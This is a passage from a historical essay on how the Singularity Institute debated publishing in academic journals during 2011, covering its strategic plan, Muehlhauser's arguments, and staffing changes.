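| Muddle | How far the wishes contradict each other | Inconsistency or incoherence |

"Extrapolation" has two rows because Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had used one word for two different ideas. Fred wants the diamond as an end, for its own sake, and box A only as a means of getting it. If someone tells him the diamond is in the other box, he will switch boxes but still want the diamond, so the new information corrects only his choice of means.

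The full proposal also includes what people would wish for if they were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together". Such a history could change what they want for its own sake. Muehlhauser, citing Timothy Schroeder's work on desire, described one way this happens, in which rewards strengthen certain pathways in the brain until something a person wanted as a means becomes an end. For example, someone might take up running to lose weight and come to love running.

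The two corrections need different justifications. Fred can confirm the first himself, because once he sees the diamond he will agree that he wanted box B. He may not agree with the second. If a longer and better education would make him stop caring about diamonds, he can reasonably ask why an AI should obey that hypothetical version of him instead of the man he is now. Philosophers had raised similar objections to idealized preference theories. A paper that used one word for both corrections could make the second look as harmless as the first.

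According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful but had left it out because the paper did not discuss building such an AI in enough detail to need it. Another reader suspected that the distinction mattered much less for CEV than for ordinary human decisions, because CEV was meant to do much to settle what people ought to value. He asked for a two-paragraph summary of the point. Muehlhauser referred him back to the post and said Yudkowsky's answer had made the matter moot.

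The other replacements are easier to make. "Uncertainty" and "inconsistency" fit Yudkowsky's definitions of "spread" and "muddle" well enough, and a philosopher would understand them at once. Muehlhauser offered no equivalent for Yudkowsky's third measure, "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain the corrected wishes to the person. "Distance" may have needed defending as a new term, and it is perhaps the idea in the essay most likely to have interested a journal.

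Muehlhauser also wanted evidence where Yudkowsky had relied on his readers' intuitions. For example, Yudkowsky often argued that human wishes are complex. Journal editors would expect him to know that the study of pleasure and desire in the brain is called affective neuroscience, and to cite researchers such as Kent Berridge, who had recently co-edited an Oxford University Press book on it. Muehlhauser thought the science overwhelmingly supported Yudkowsky's claim. In this case, the extra reading would have strengthened the argument as well as making it more acceptable to an editor.

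### Who the papers were for

Yudkowsky joined the discussion by asking whether people agreed that publishing an idea in a philosophy journal would only allow academics to talk about it without losing face, and that the author would then have to write a separate essay for anyone who wanted to understand it, philosophers included.

Most of those who answered disagreed. One said that needless jargon was common in philosophy but avoidable. Another was baffled that Yudkowsky could mean it, given how often he cited philosophers such as Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and Derek Parfit. Muehlhauser asked whether Bostrom's journal articles needed rewriting before people could understand them. He said he found the style of mainstream philosophy much easier to follow than the CEV paper.

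Yudkowsky agreed that the CEV paper needed rewriting and that Bostrom wrote clearly. He had been annoyed by a paper by the philosopher David Sobel, which Muehlhauser had linked as a major work on informed preferences. Yudkowsky had hoped it would help him with the details of extrapolating someone's volition, but he gave up after a couple of pages. He worried that if Friendly AI became an academic subject, people would win prestige by writing papers that were hard to read. He wrote that perhaps the subject should have a fence around it to keep out anyone who could not write plain English.

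Muehlhauser also called the Sobel paper a bad model, but said the subject could not be kept separate from academia. Academics were already turning it into a major field, and the name "machine ethics" looked likely to win. He argued that clear papers from the institute would stand out among papers that proposed, for example, machines that followed Kant's ethics.

Yudkowsky then questioned the whole aim. He wrote that "the general public and competent AGI researchers are the actual audience", and that the institute could probably ignore anything philosophers had written for each other. If a philosopher had something to contribute, he could rewrite it in ordinary English. Yudkowsky would also reject any theory that did not treat moral facts as part of the natural world, because nobody could turn it into a computer program. He admitted there was some case for reaching the real audience indirectly,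 through philosophy journals, but did not want anyone to mistake this for the goal.

His plans for the year fit this view, since he meant to reach the public and researchers directly. The staff had told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books on rationality for a wide readership. He would also attend the 2011 AGI conference at Google, where he hoped to make connections for a future team to build Friendly AI.

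Muehlhauser replied that competent AGI researchers were the people who read *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*, so the institute should write in the language of those journals. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* had much the same style requirements, though it was new and less strict. The institute also needed decision theory and the logic of obligation and permission, and people who worked on those subjects published throughout philosophy. He added that philosophers often had good reasons for their jargon, giving the distinction between means and ends as an example.

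This answer is only partly convincing. His evidence was that such work appeared in those two journals, which shows where authors publish but not what AI engineers read. In the same thread he had listed suitable journals by subject, and he put *IEEE Intelligent Systems* under both machine ethics and AGI, but *Minds and Machines* under machine ethics and not AGI. His point about decision theory is stronger, because the specialists the institute wanted to learn from in that field were philosophers. He had no answer about the general public, who do not read journals.

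### Two people who could write them

One reader was surprised that the institute was not already doing all this, since it was trying so hard to get academics to take it seriously. The reply began, "Simply put, we don't have anyone who can except Carl Shulman and myself." The writer was busy with a book, so this was evidently Yudkowsky, the staff member who was writing books that spring. He thought Shulman was working on papers, though perhaps not as his highest priority.

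Even the count of two may be too high. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky's papers did not yet meet the standard, and Yudkowsky had just said that he stopped reading one of the main articles on his own subject after a few pages. Muehlhauser agreed with a commenter that Yudkowsky should leave the literature searches to others. Shulman had written his papers as a volunteer, and the institute did not hire him as a researcher until the end of that summer, Muehlhauser said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011). But Yudkowsky did not count Anna Salamon, who was also looking for places to publish, or two others who were preparing work for the AGI conference.

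As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody at the institute had trained mainly in philosophy. He thought the institute had been wise to spend its money on mathematicians and fundraisers instead, but this meant a push to publish depended on people who had other things to do.

Yudkowsky suggested that the institute might hire a professor to supervise a postdoctoral researcher, who would come through the Visiting Fellows programme and write the papers, though he warned that this would not be easy. The staff had told Karnofsky that the programme, which cost about $15,000 a month, would end in its current form at the end of March. A "Rationality Bootcamp" would replace it from June to mid-August, which is too short a time to learn to write for journals.

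When someone in the thread asked who would be willing to search the literature for the institute's researchers, another reader voted for Muehlhauser. He had done the reading and was enthusiastic, and said he would love to write a new version of the CEV paper with Yudkowsky for an AI journal, but he could not afford to go on for long without a salary. A commenter told him that a fellowship would cover his living expenses and would probably lead to a permanent research post. Muehlhauser went to the institute in April and posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* on the 10th.

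## April to December 2011: insiders' reasons against journals

Muehlhauser moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2011, and by the 10th he had changed his mind about journals. He had been there ten days at most. His new post, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, was only a few lines long. He said he had just learned of some "pretty good reasons" against publishing, and listed four:

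1. Texts posted on websites, such as Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's drafts, seemed to get more attention and do more good than articles in journals.
2. Journal articles take a lot of time, money and expertise to produce.
3. Authors have to get past obstacles such as biased reviewers and journals' dislike of new ideas.
4. It is easier to work with established academics who have already got past those obstacles, and to influence them, as Shulman was doing.

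Muehlhauser still saw strong reasons to write in standard academic form, because it is easy to read. When one commenter asked whether the post was a placeholder for something as well argued as the March one, he replied that he probably wouldn't take the time to elaborate. Another asked whether the four points were new to him or had only become more persuasive, and he said it was a bit of both.

Later that year, in the LessWrong thread *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor...*, a reader asked the institute to publish its reasons for every major strategic decision. Muehlhauser explained this one soon afterwards in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, which he posted with a transcript on 10 December. In the video, he answered some of the questions he had invited on LessWrong in November, hours after becoming executive director.

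Muehlhauser was asked how he would deal with the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". He at first took this to mean its shortage of articles in journals such as *Risk Analysis* and *Minds and Machines*. He said this had been his own biggest concern when he first got involved, until he learned why the institute did not push harder to publish in journals. He again gave four reasons, which differed slightly from his earlier four.

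| Subject | April 2011 | December 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Web texts get more attention and do more good | More people read blog posts and online drafts than journals |
| Work | Articles need much time, money and expertise | Most of the work is revision after the main ideas are on paper |
| Obstacles | Biased reviewers and dislike of novelty | Biased reviewers and dislike of anything that sounds weird |
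| Influence | Working with established academics is easier | Not mentioned |
| Delay | Not mentioned | Publication takes four months to two years longer |

Muehlhauser did not explain the changes, but comments on his April post may have contributed to them. One reader questioned whether working with academics was an alternative to publishing. Another looked up how long several journals took to publish and found an average of well over a year.

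When he summarised his March post for the video, he also recalled only four of its five reasons for publishing and left out criticism. So in December he weighed the drawbacks of journals against what they could do for the institute's reputation and recruitment, but did not consider the mistakes that referees might find.

### Who reads what

Shulman gave the best evidence that a web document could reach academics. On the day he commented on the April post, he had read the dissertation of a philosophy student at Rutgers, whose department the standard ranking put second in the world. The dissertation was about how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is right, and it explored strategies that help with a wide range of goals, especially those people would have under idealised conditions. In the introduction, the student named three inspirations: John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's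 *A Theory of Justice*, and *Creating Friendly AI*, which was discussed at greater length than the other two.

*Creating Friendly AI* was ten years old and had never been peer reviewed. But the case involved only one student, and Shulman introduced it as a "funny story". He then added a note saying that he favoured publishing in mainstream venues. His disagreement with Muehlhauser's conclusion matters because Muehlhauser had used Shulman's work as his example of a better method, and because Shulman had more experience of writing papers with academics than Muehlhauser did.

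Another commenter pointed out that several recent papers cited Yudkowsky's online tutorial on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Someone then checked Google Scholar and found that each of Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press, had more citations than the tutorial, although the chapters were much more recent. The comparison is rough, because the tutorial was for beginners and the chapters were about something else. But Yudkowsky wrote all three, so if the institute wanted academic readers, the result counts against Muehlhauser's first reason.

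Bostrom's drafts were also a poor example. A reader noted that they had presumably gone on to appear in journals, so their popularity was no reason to avoid journals. The reply was that posting a text directly is easier, and that the drafts seemed to have had more effect than the journals' subscribers could account for. But an author can do both, posting a draft for the many people who will only read it online and submitting it to a journal for those who want to see that it has passed review.

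Muehlhauser had better evidence about donors and recruits, though he did not use it for this argument. Elsewhere in the video he said that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, brought in perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money from the institute's summer 2011 appeal. He had not expected it to have much impact. No journal article had done anything comparable for the institute.

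The video brought in volunteers. Muehlhauser had asked several times for people who could write research papers, and he posted one of the emails he received, from a first-year mathematics student who had cared about threats to human survival since the age of twelve. The institute could evidently find enthusiastic young people online, but journals were supposed to reach trained researchers who could write the papers straight away.

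### The extra work

In April, a commenter responded to Muehlhauser's second reason. The commenter said that the articles take time, money and expertise to write anyway, and asked how much more it would take to make a finished one suitable for a journal.

This was the right question, since Muehlhauser wanted the institute to write in academic form anyway. Once a paper is in that form, the remaining work is to choose a journal, submit the paper and respond to the referees.

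In December he answered that, in many cases, this remainder takes most of a writer's time. It comes after a journal has accepted the article, when the core ideas are already written up. He called this work "tweaking" and estimated that it took dozens and dozens of hours, which the writer could have spent on new safety strategies or more working papers.

He gave no example, and the claim is hard to reconcile with how journals work. Editors usually demand the heaviest revisions before they accept a paper. In March, Muehlhauser himself had said that most of the effort comes before submission. Dozens of hours is still a lot of time for an institute with so few researchers, but it is a modest addition to a paper that took several hundred hours to research and write.

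Some of those hours also improve the paper. One commenter, who knew peer review's "annoyances and flaws", said that a journal returns a pretty good paper with detailed criticisms and suggestions and an invitation to revise it, and that the paper is probably really good by the time it is published. Muehlhauser did not address this benefit in December. He spoke of getting ideas out so that others could "improve and build on" them, but LessWrong's members were not a full substitute for referees, as Wei Dai's discovery about CEV in March had shown.

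His third reason, the obstacles, may have applied more to the institute than to most authors, because a referee who finds the idea of an intelligence explosion absurd can reject even a careful paper about it. But the institute had submitted so little that it had hardly tested this. When some members worried that good papers would lend undeserved prestige to bad journals, another replied that the institute would have such problems only once its work was publishable enough.

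### Peer review as a filter

The commenter who praised referees' suggestions also defended the habit of ignoring papers that have not passed review. An author writing on a website can exaggerate, misdescribe his opponents' views, or cite only the studies that suit him. Specialists in the same subject will notice, but a researcher from a neighbouring field may not, and can reasonably give more weight to a paper that referees have checked. Most of the academics the institute hoped to interest were in that position, because hardly anyone specialised in Friendly AI.

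Others were harsher. One commenter paraphrased a speaker at a conference on science and scepticism as saying that authors who have not passed peer review almost certainly can't, and that readers should treat their work like the ramblings of Time Cube, a notorious crank website. Another quoted an essay, *The Singularity as Religion*, whose author complained that believers in the singularity did not seem interested in writing for peer-reviewed journals. He compared them to what the physicist Richard Feynman called "cargo cult science", work that imitates the outward forms of science without its substance. A reader objected that the rat psychologists Feynman criticised had published papers. This is a fair point about Feynman, but it would not have changed the essayist's opinion of the institute.

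Defenders of unpublished work cited Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. He posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal, but other mathematicians later published full accounts of it. A commenter pointed out that the Clay Mathematics Institute offered Perelman its prize only in 2010, because the institute requires a solution to stand unchallenged for some years after peer-reviewed publication.

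Perelman also already had a reputation. Someone asked whether anyone would have noticed the proof if he had been "some guy". A commenter replied that he might have had to write to a few mathematicians, as Srinivasa Ramanujan did from India in 1912 and 1913. Ramanujan sent his theorems to three academics at Cambridge, and one, G. H. Hardy, recognised how good they were. The commenter took this as a sign that the barrier was low, since three letters were enough. Another reader asked how many people like Ramanujan had given up before anyone answered, which nobody could know.

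Both examples come from mathematics, where an expert can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. Even so, a mathematician in the thread said that people are slightly more likely to read an online paper if a good journal has accepted it. Most of the institute's arguments were forecasts and philosophy, which are much harder to check, so readers had more reason to rely on the author's credentials or the journal's reputation.

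The longest argument under the December video, about Muehlhauser repeatedly saying "at Singularity Institute" without "the", shows how quickly people judge an organisation by small signs. One reader complained that the omission made the institute sound like "a fly-by-night commercial outfit", and he counted it as evidence, though not strong evidence, that the institute was a scam. Several people agreed with him about the grammar.

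### Leaving journals to Oxford

One comment on the April post read, in full, "Division of Labour: FHI does journals, SIAI doesn't?" FHI was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

The idea had several advantages. Oxford's researchers knew how to write for journals and needed publications for their careers. The Singularity Institute's staff could give them ideas and criticism and spend the rest of their time on problems that no journal was seeking papers on. Muehlhauser's fourth reason in April was similar, and in December he still praised the Oxford group's work and said he always looked forward to what it would do next. The group was about to especially emphasize the risks of AI.

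The arrangement would have spread the ideas but done much less for the institute's reputation. In April a reader asked whether a paper co-authored by Shulman would count as a mainstream publication by the institute. The reply was that it would, in a sense, but that so far Shulman had usually been thanked in the acknowledgements, which few readers look at. A donor trying to judge the institute's staff would have learned little from an article by Bostrom, however much Shulman had contributed.

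Co-authorship, which Shulman already practised, avoided most of this problem. But a co-author from the institute has to do part of the work of publishing, so the institute would still be writing for journals, with less work. Co-authorship also depended on what interested the people at Oxford.

### The Polymath Project

In December, Muehlhauser made a new argument, about delay. He said that academics who want a permanent post have to publish in journals, but that people trying to solve hard problems quickly should not wait up to two years for publication. To illustrate this, he read out a long passage about the Polymath Project, an experiment in mathematics, from the physicist Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery*.

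In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medal winner, invited his blog's readers to help him solve a hard problem in public. Online projects usually divide the work into many small tasks, such as counting birds. According to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, Gowers wanted to know whether commenters could solve a problem that can't be divided this way.

He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which resembles a game of tic-tac-toe in many dimensions. Its simplest interesting form concerns strings whose digits are all 1, 2 or 3. A line is the three strings produced by taking a pattern with at least one blank and filling all its blanks with 1, then all with 2, then all with 3. If x marks a blank, the pattern 1x3x gives the line 1131, 1232 and 1333. The theorem is that anyone who keeps a fixed share of all the strings of a given length, say one in a thousand,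 must keep at least one complete line if the strings are long enough, whichever strings they choose.

Mathematicians already knew that this was true. Gowers was looking for a more straightforward proof, as Inverse's *Dream Teams* explained.

Nobody commented for seven hours. Then Jozsef Solymosi, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, suggested an easier version of the problem that might help with the original. Fifteen minutes later Jason Dyer, a high-school teacher in Arizona, added a thought, and Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, commented three minutes after that. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments containing more than 170,000 words. They made mistakes in public and corrected each other. Gowers then announced that he was confident they had solved his problem, along with a harder one that included it as a special case. Barany wrote in *"But this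 is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions"*, a study of the project, that the results surprised even the most optimistic participants.

Muehlhauser said that the institute had already done the same thing with decision theory, though not quite as fast. Yudkowsky had written a few blog posts about open problems, and LessWrong's members had proposed solutions and repeatedly improved them. The work continued at a workshop and on a mailing list that was still active in December 2011, and none of it had gone through a journal.

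One of the problems is Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is almost never wrong has put $1,000 in an open box. He has also put $1 million in a closed box if he expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if he expected the player to take both. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Yet people who take only the closed box nearly always end up much richer. An AI might face a similar problem in practice, since another program could read its code and predict what it will do.

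The discussion resembled Polymath in some ways. It was open to people without credentials, and some of the best ideas came from outside the staff. Wei Dai, for instance, set out updateless decision theory, an influential approach, in a 2009 LessWrong post. Waiting for referees between proposals would have made no sense.

But the Polymath mathematicians knew what they were looking for and could tell when they had found it. Decision theorists disagree about what a rational agent should do in Newcomb's problem, so a group can improve its answer for years without convincing anyone outside. Polymath also had two of the world's best-known mathematicians, and Gowers contributed more numbered steps than anyone else. Their reputations alone gave other experts a reason to check the result. Muehlhauser offered no comparable figures or finished result for the institute's discussions, only his own judgement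 that they were making original progress quite rapidly.

Polymath's participants also published their result. Nielsen noted that months of tidying up remained after the 37 days. The group wrote a paper under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath and posted it online, and the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field, published it in 2012. The project is good evidence that researchers should solve problems in quick conversations instead of through journals, but it gives them no reason to leave the solutions unpublished.

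### What Muehlhauser concluded

Muehlhauser's position was milder than the title of his April post suggests. He said in December that the institute needed to publish more research, both in and out of mainstream journals, but that "most of what we publish should be blog posts and working papers". He thought it would sometimes be worth turning a working paper into a journal article, if this did not take too much effort or time. He was also happy when other people published on these subjects in journals, because prestige draws attention to neglected topics.

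But the institute had few working papers to show either. Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 had yet to be written. The reader who had asked about rigour wanted to see, within 15 years, a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI that he could shelve beside the standard works on causality, computation and machine learning. He had not meant journals in particular. Muehlhauser liked the idea but said that such a textbook should not explain how to build a dangerous AI, for the same reason that nobody should publish instructions for making a deadly synthetic virus.

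A reader posting as bryjnar asked where the progress was if the institute was so focused on solving important problems. He saw Yudkowsky's draft on timeless decision theory as a step in the right direction but wanted much more like it. He thought the draft needed tightening and that submitting it to a journal would help a great deal. Failing that, he thought public drafts would at least let outsiders assess the work. He argued that until the institute produced credible documents showing rigorous progress, people would think it lacked rigour, and outsiders would worry that those people were right.

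Muehlhauser quoted this last point and replied, "I couldn't agree more." He said he talked almost non-stop to his colleagues about the need to publish their research, and was squeezing in hours to write papers himself. He admitted that most of these papers would only summarise what the institute already thought, but said nobody had yet set out even the basics clearly, which made further research harder.

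Another commenter predicted that the institute would consider most of its real progress too dangerous to release. In reply, bryjnar said this would create a dilemma, because the institute needed people to take it seriously but could not show them why they should. Muehlhauser doubted that most of the work was too dangerous, and said that quite a lot of research could be done openly. Someone else suggested that careful public work on the safe topics would give people a reason to trust the institute on the secret ones.

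In the same exchange, Muehlhauser returned to Yudkowsky's argument that people who complained about the lack of a PhD would have rejected the institute anyway. He thought the complaint "you don't publish enough research" was different, and might well be many people's real reason.

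## August to December 2011: the strategic plan and the new director

On 26 August 2011, eleven years after its founding, the Singularity Institute published its first strategic plan. Muehlhauser had led the writing. In April he had listed reasons not to write for journals, but the plan made published research the institute's top priority for 2011–2012.

### Writing the plan

Muehlhauser was an unpaid intern when he wrote the strategic plan. In the *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he said the plan was one of his first projects and that he spent more than a hundred hours on it, working with everyone in the organisation. Louie Helm, then another volunteer, helped him write it, and the board approved it. Vassar signed the opening letter as president, writing that the institute's research and academic outreach had "set the agenda" for making advanced AI beneficial. That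 description was generous, since Muehlhauser had pointed out in March that the institute had never had an article in an established journal.

The staff had good reason to explain themselves to donors, because in February they had told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, and he had published his notes of the conversation. The strategic plan described what the institute would do if donations stayed level, and what it would add if they rose by $500,000 and stayed there. Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, announced the plan on LessWrong as part of an effort to be more open.

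The strategic plan brought in at least one donation. A reader who commented on Anissimov's *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) had given $500 in January and had not been thinking of giving again, especially after reading the "disappointing" GiveWell interview. The plan persuaded the reader to give another $500. The reader mentioned the steps towards transparency and efficiency and the outreach to other organisations, but not the research.

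### What the plan says about papers

The plan has three strategies: solve open problems in Friendly AI theory and related fields, mobilise people and other resources, and improve how the institute runs. Papers come under the second. The whole entry reads, "Spread our message and clarify our arguments with public-facing academic deliverables." It comes between an item on LessWrong and one on building relationships with philanthropists, humanists and critical thinkers. The item on the institute's website lists five specific steps, from a redesign to making videos, but the item on papers lists none.

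The Singularity Institute had other methods for solving the problems themselves, none of which depended on publishing the results. Staff would write down the open problems, then look for people to work on them at universities, mathematics olympiads and programming contests. They would also estimate the current danger from AI and build detailed models of how an intelligence explosion could happen, which the 2010 summary by Yudkowsky and his colleagues had left to others. With the extra $500,000 a year, they would offer large prizes for solutions, run workshops, and invite tenured professors to spend sabbaticals at the institute. A LessWrong reader doubted that the prizes were necessary, because the reader thought mathematicians cared more about a good problem than about cash. The reader thought the hard part was stating the problems precisely enough to post on a site like MathOverflow, where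 mathematicians answer each other's questions.

The staff listed "public-facing research" first among their near-term priorities. They wrote that publishing more research would "make direct progress on our core mission" and make the institute more credible, which would help it raise money and work with the most talented researchers.

The claim about direct progress is weaker. In December Muehlhauser named four papers he was writing or had written, and he thought only one, a list of open problems in Friendly AI, could count as significant research progress. This fits the role of papers in the strategic plan, which was to tell outsiders what the institute already thought.

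The argument from credibility had more support, since Karnofsky was waiting for achievements, but he was only one evaluator. The plan contains no evidence that papers would bring in money or talent. Under its next priority, the staff would seek both in a different way, through the rationality community and Yudkowsky's books, which they hoped might reach the technical researchers they needed.

### Why Muehlhauser could put research first

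The plan conflicts with Muehlhauser's April post less than it seems to. It never mentions journals, and a working paper on the institute's own website is also public-facing research. Even in April, he wanted the institute to write in standard academic form. He objected to the time and obstacles involved in publishing in journals.

The Springer volume, whose editors already took the subject seriously, avoided much of this. Essays were due only five weeks after the plan came out. A chapter would still take the staff weeks to write, but they could expect a decision from one group of editors instead of submitting to one journal after another.

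Muehlhauser was also writing on behalf of other people. In February, before Muehlhauser arrived, the staff had told Karnofsky that they were pushing to publish in traditional journals. Shulman still favoured mainstream publication. As an intern who consulted everyone and needed the board's approval, Muehlhauser probably wrote what his colleagues could agree on, and they could all agree that the institute should publish more, whatever they thought of journals.

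That agreement left open how much effort should go into getting papers through review. The institute needed at least some papers to pass review if they were to make it more credible, but it did not need review to spread its arguments quickly. The plan includes both goals and does not specify how the staff should divide their time between them.

### One target and several estimates

The plan gives no number of papers or chapters. Its only figures for research are for people: four to eight more unpaid research associates if donations stayed level, and two more full-time researchers if donations rose.

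The only numerical target for publications from that year appeared a month earlier, in MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011). The staff told donors that in the coming year they would publish three chapters in the Springer volume, "along with several other papers". Anissimov and Muehlhauser gave no figure in MIRI's long September interview (2011). In December, MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) asked for money for "new research papers" without saying how many.

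Other numbers from the period are easy to mistake for targets:

| Date | Figure | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | 7 research papers | Published since the start of 2010 |
| July 2011 | 3 Springer chapters and "several other papers" | Target for the coming year |
| December 2011 | 3 Springer chapters and 4 other papers | Written during 2011, according to the staff |
| December 2011 | 30 to 40 papers | Muehlhauser's estimate of those ready to write up |
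| November 2012 | 26 articles | Muehlhauser's wish list for the whole field |

In the summer the staff had promised to publish chapters in the Springer book, and in the winter appeal they listed the chapters as written among the year's accomplishments. But MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) shows Muehlhauser and Salamon making "continued progress" that month on their overview of the intelligence explosion, and Shulman and Armstrong still working on their paper about arms races. Both chapters may have been complete drafts under revision, but neither was finished.

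Muehlhauser gave his estimate of 30 to 40 papers in the December video while appealing for help. He said the papers were "just waiting to be written" and that all he needed was researchers who could write them up, as working papers "or maybe even journal articles". At the 2011 rate of seven chapters and papers a year, the existing staff would have taken four to six years to write them all, even if no new ideas were added.

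He was probably too optimistic when he said that "the conceptual work has been done". Writing up the institute's unpublished ideas was likely to lead to discoveries like Wei Dai's about CEV, and some of the 30 to 40 papers would have needed new arguments or turned out to be unnecessary.

The staff did keep a private list, which one of them described in the comments on the plan as "an internal roadmap of papers" that would clarify and extend the institute's standard arguments and answer many public objections. The staff member was wary of replying to every critic, because that would take time from the institute's main work. Early in 2012, in *High impact interview 1*, Muehlhauser told 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, that he had been writing a list of potential papers on AI risk. The wish list of November 2012, which he discussed in *Desired articles on AI risk?*,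 was for researchers everywhere, and he listed it alongside 17 articles and books already on the way.

The plan set no numerical target, so almost any output would satisfy it. When the staff reviewed the plan the following July, they listed academic deliverables among the goals they had achieved, citing three forthcoming articles they had already posted online (MIRI, 2012).

### A new director and fewer researchers

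The staff changed quickly after the plan came out. Jasen Murray, who had run the Visiting Fellows programme, resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity. On 1 September the institute hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow and Helm as director of development, shortly after hiring Shulman. All three had volunteered first, which was how the institute usually chose staff. Muehlhauser told Anissimov that the institute now had eight full-time employees, who together cost $368,000 a year. Four were research fellows: Yudkowsky, Salamon, Shulman and Muehlhauser.

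Vassar was meanwhile starting a company in personalised medicine. He kept the title of president and went on networking for the institute, but gave up his salary, which Muehlhauser said was Vassar's own idea. Somebody else had to run the organisation, and in November Muehlhauser became executive director, only nine months after he first contacted the institute. He had thought he wasn't special enough even for an unpaid fellowship, and Helm had to persuade him over Skype to apply.

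A LessWrong reader asked whether it would look bad to have a director who had so recently been an intern. Muehlhauser answered that this was not really a worry. He said that you did not have to "pay your dues" at the institute, and that the leadership put people wherever they could do the most good. That is a reasonable way to run a small charity, but the reader had asked how the appointment would look to outsiders. The plan's case for papers rested on the same concern. A professor or donor who judged the institute by its credentials would now find it led by a man who had left an IT job in the spring and had never published in a philosophy journal.

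The appointment also left Muehlhauser less time for research. He said that the research team "took a hit" when he changed roles, and asked people who could write working papers to email him. He told 80,000 Hours that he had logged an average of 61 hours of work a week since September, but was now managing more than 80 projects. He sometimes had to drop everything else for a few days to finish a research paper.

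### Separating out rationality training

The plan's first step for improving the institute was to encourage a new organisation to take over its rationality teaching. In the summer of 2011 the institute had held a week-long Rationality Minicamp and a ten-week Rationality Boot Camp, where Muehlhauser and others taught subjects such as how to update beliefs with probability theory. The staff wanted the institute to focus on Friendly AI research instead. Muehlhauser told Anissimov that people found it confusing for one organisation to work on both advanced AI and human rationality.

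Several LessWrong readers agreed, for different reasons. One pointed out that many atheists and sceptics who liked rational thinking considered the singularity a fringe belief. He thought linking rationality to the singularity was more likely to damage the reputation of rationality than to improve that of AI risk. Another thought a self-supporting training programme in every major city would be wonderful but could take over the institute's attention. A third asked why the staff were not also separating out the Singularity Summit, and learned that they might at some point but thought separating out rationality training was more urgent.

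The separation would eventually leave more time for research, but in late 2011 it left less, because the staff assigned two of their researchers to design the new organisation. Anissimov (2011), in *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute*, reported on 11 December that Salamon and Yudkowsky were building its curriculum. Salamon was also working on papers. Yudkowsky planned to return to AI full time once the new group was running, which the staff did not expect until late 2012 or early 2013. They provisionally called the group "Rationality Org", and it later became the Center for Applied Rationality.

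By December, three of the four research fellows were running the institute or setting up another one. The fourth, Shulman, was writing his two current papers with Armstrong and Bostrom at Oxford. He also spent part of his time with the "optimal philanthropy" movement, which tries to find the ways of giving that do the most good and later became known as effective altruism. The plan made published research the institute's first priority, but most of the people who could have written it were busy with other items in the plan.

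The seven remaining staff did a great deal of research that they did not publish. In his report for December, Muehlhauser listed work on population ethics, brain-computer interfaces, the risk of nuclear extinction and several other subjects. He wrote that most of the institute's research took one to three years to reach a published paper, if it ever did, and that this was normal for research institutes. This meant that outsiders had no way to judge most of the staff's work, and he began the monthly reports because supporters had complained that they did not know what the institute was doing.

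### "Essentially no academics"

In November, Muehlhauser invited questions on LessWrong, and a reader posting as quartz asked about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Quartz wrote that essentially no academics believed the institute was producing high-quality research. He expected this to hurt the plan to recruit through professors, who were unlikely to send their best students to a group they did not respect.

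He supported this with Yudkowsky's remark at that year's Singularity Summit that most of what one needs to know to build a Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI in general. If so, researchers in AI and machine learning should have been able to recognise good work by the institute. As far as quartz could see, they did not. He thought that most of the papers on its website, including Yudkowsky's on timeless decision theory, were high-level arguments rather than technical work those researchers would value.

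James Miller, an economist at Smith College, replied that he believed high-quality research was going on there, and gave his job title and his doctorate from Chicago. When somebody asked what he had seen, Miller said he was writing a book on the singularity, had read most of Yudkowsky's work, and thought highly of it and of Shulman's papers. He was an exception to quartz's claim, but he was not independent of the institute. He had spoken at the Singularity Summit, and the plan lists him among the speakers who went on to do work relevant to the institute's mission.

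Another defender wrote that Chalmers, Omohundro, Miller and Bostrom had all found the institute helpful in their work. The staff had gone further in the July appeal, telling donors that they had helped Chalmers write his paper on the singularity, which led to a special issue of a journal and the Springer book. According to this defender, Chalmers also considered the institute's work on decision theory a major advance, but was frustrated that nobody had done more to explain it to academic philosophers and decision theorists. The defender admitted that these supporters were a minority and that the institute was not well integrated with academia.

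Chalmers's opinion, if reported accurately, is a better argument for publishing than anything in the plan. He was a leading philosopher who had read the work and liked it, and he thought his colleagues would want to know about it. Quartz's complaint called for a different remedy, because a clear summary of the institute's views in an academic book would not have impressed a machine-learning researcher who wanted theorems or experiments, and most of what Muehlhauser was writing was summary.

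Other readers asked about recruits, and one observed that Yudkowsky's years of blogging had apparently not yet produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher for the institute. The reply was that a growing number of talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing interest, and some were pursuing doctorates in AI, but there was not much of a core team for them to join. Muehlhauser himself had come to the institute's attention through his popular LessWrong posts, and spent less than three months as a research fellow before becoming director.

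### The money

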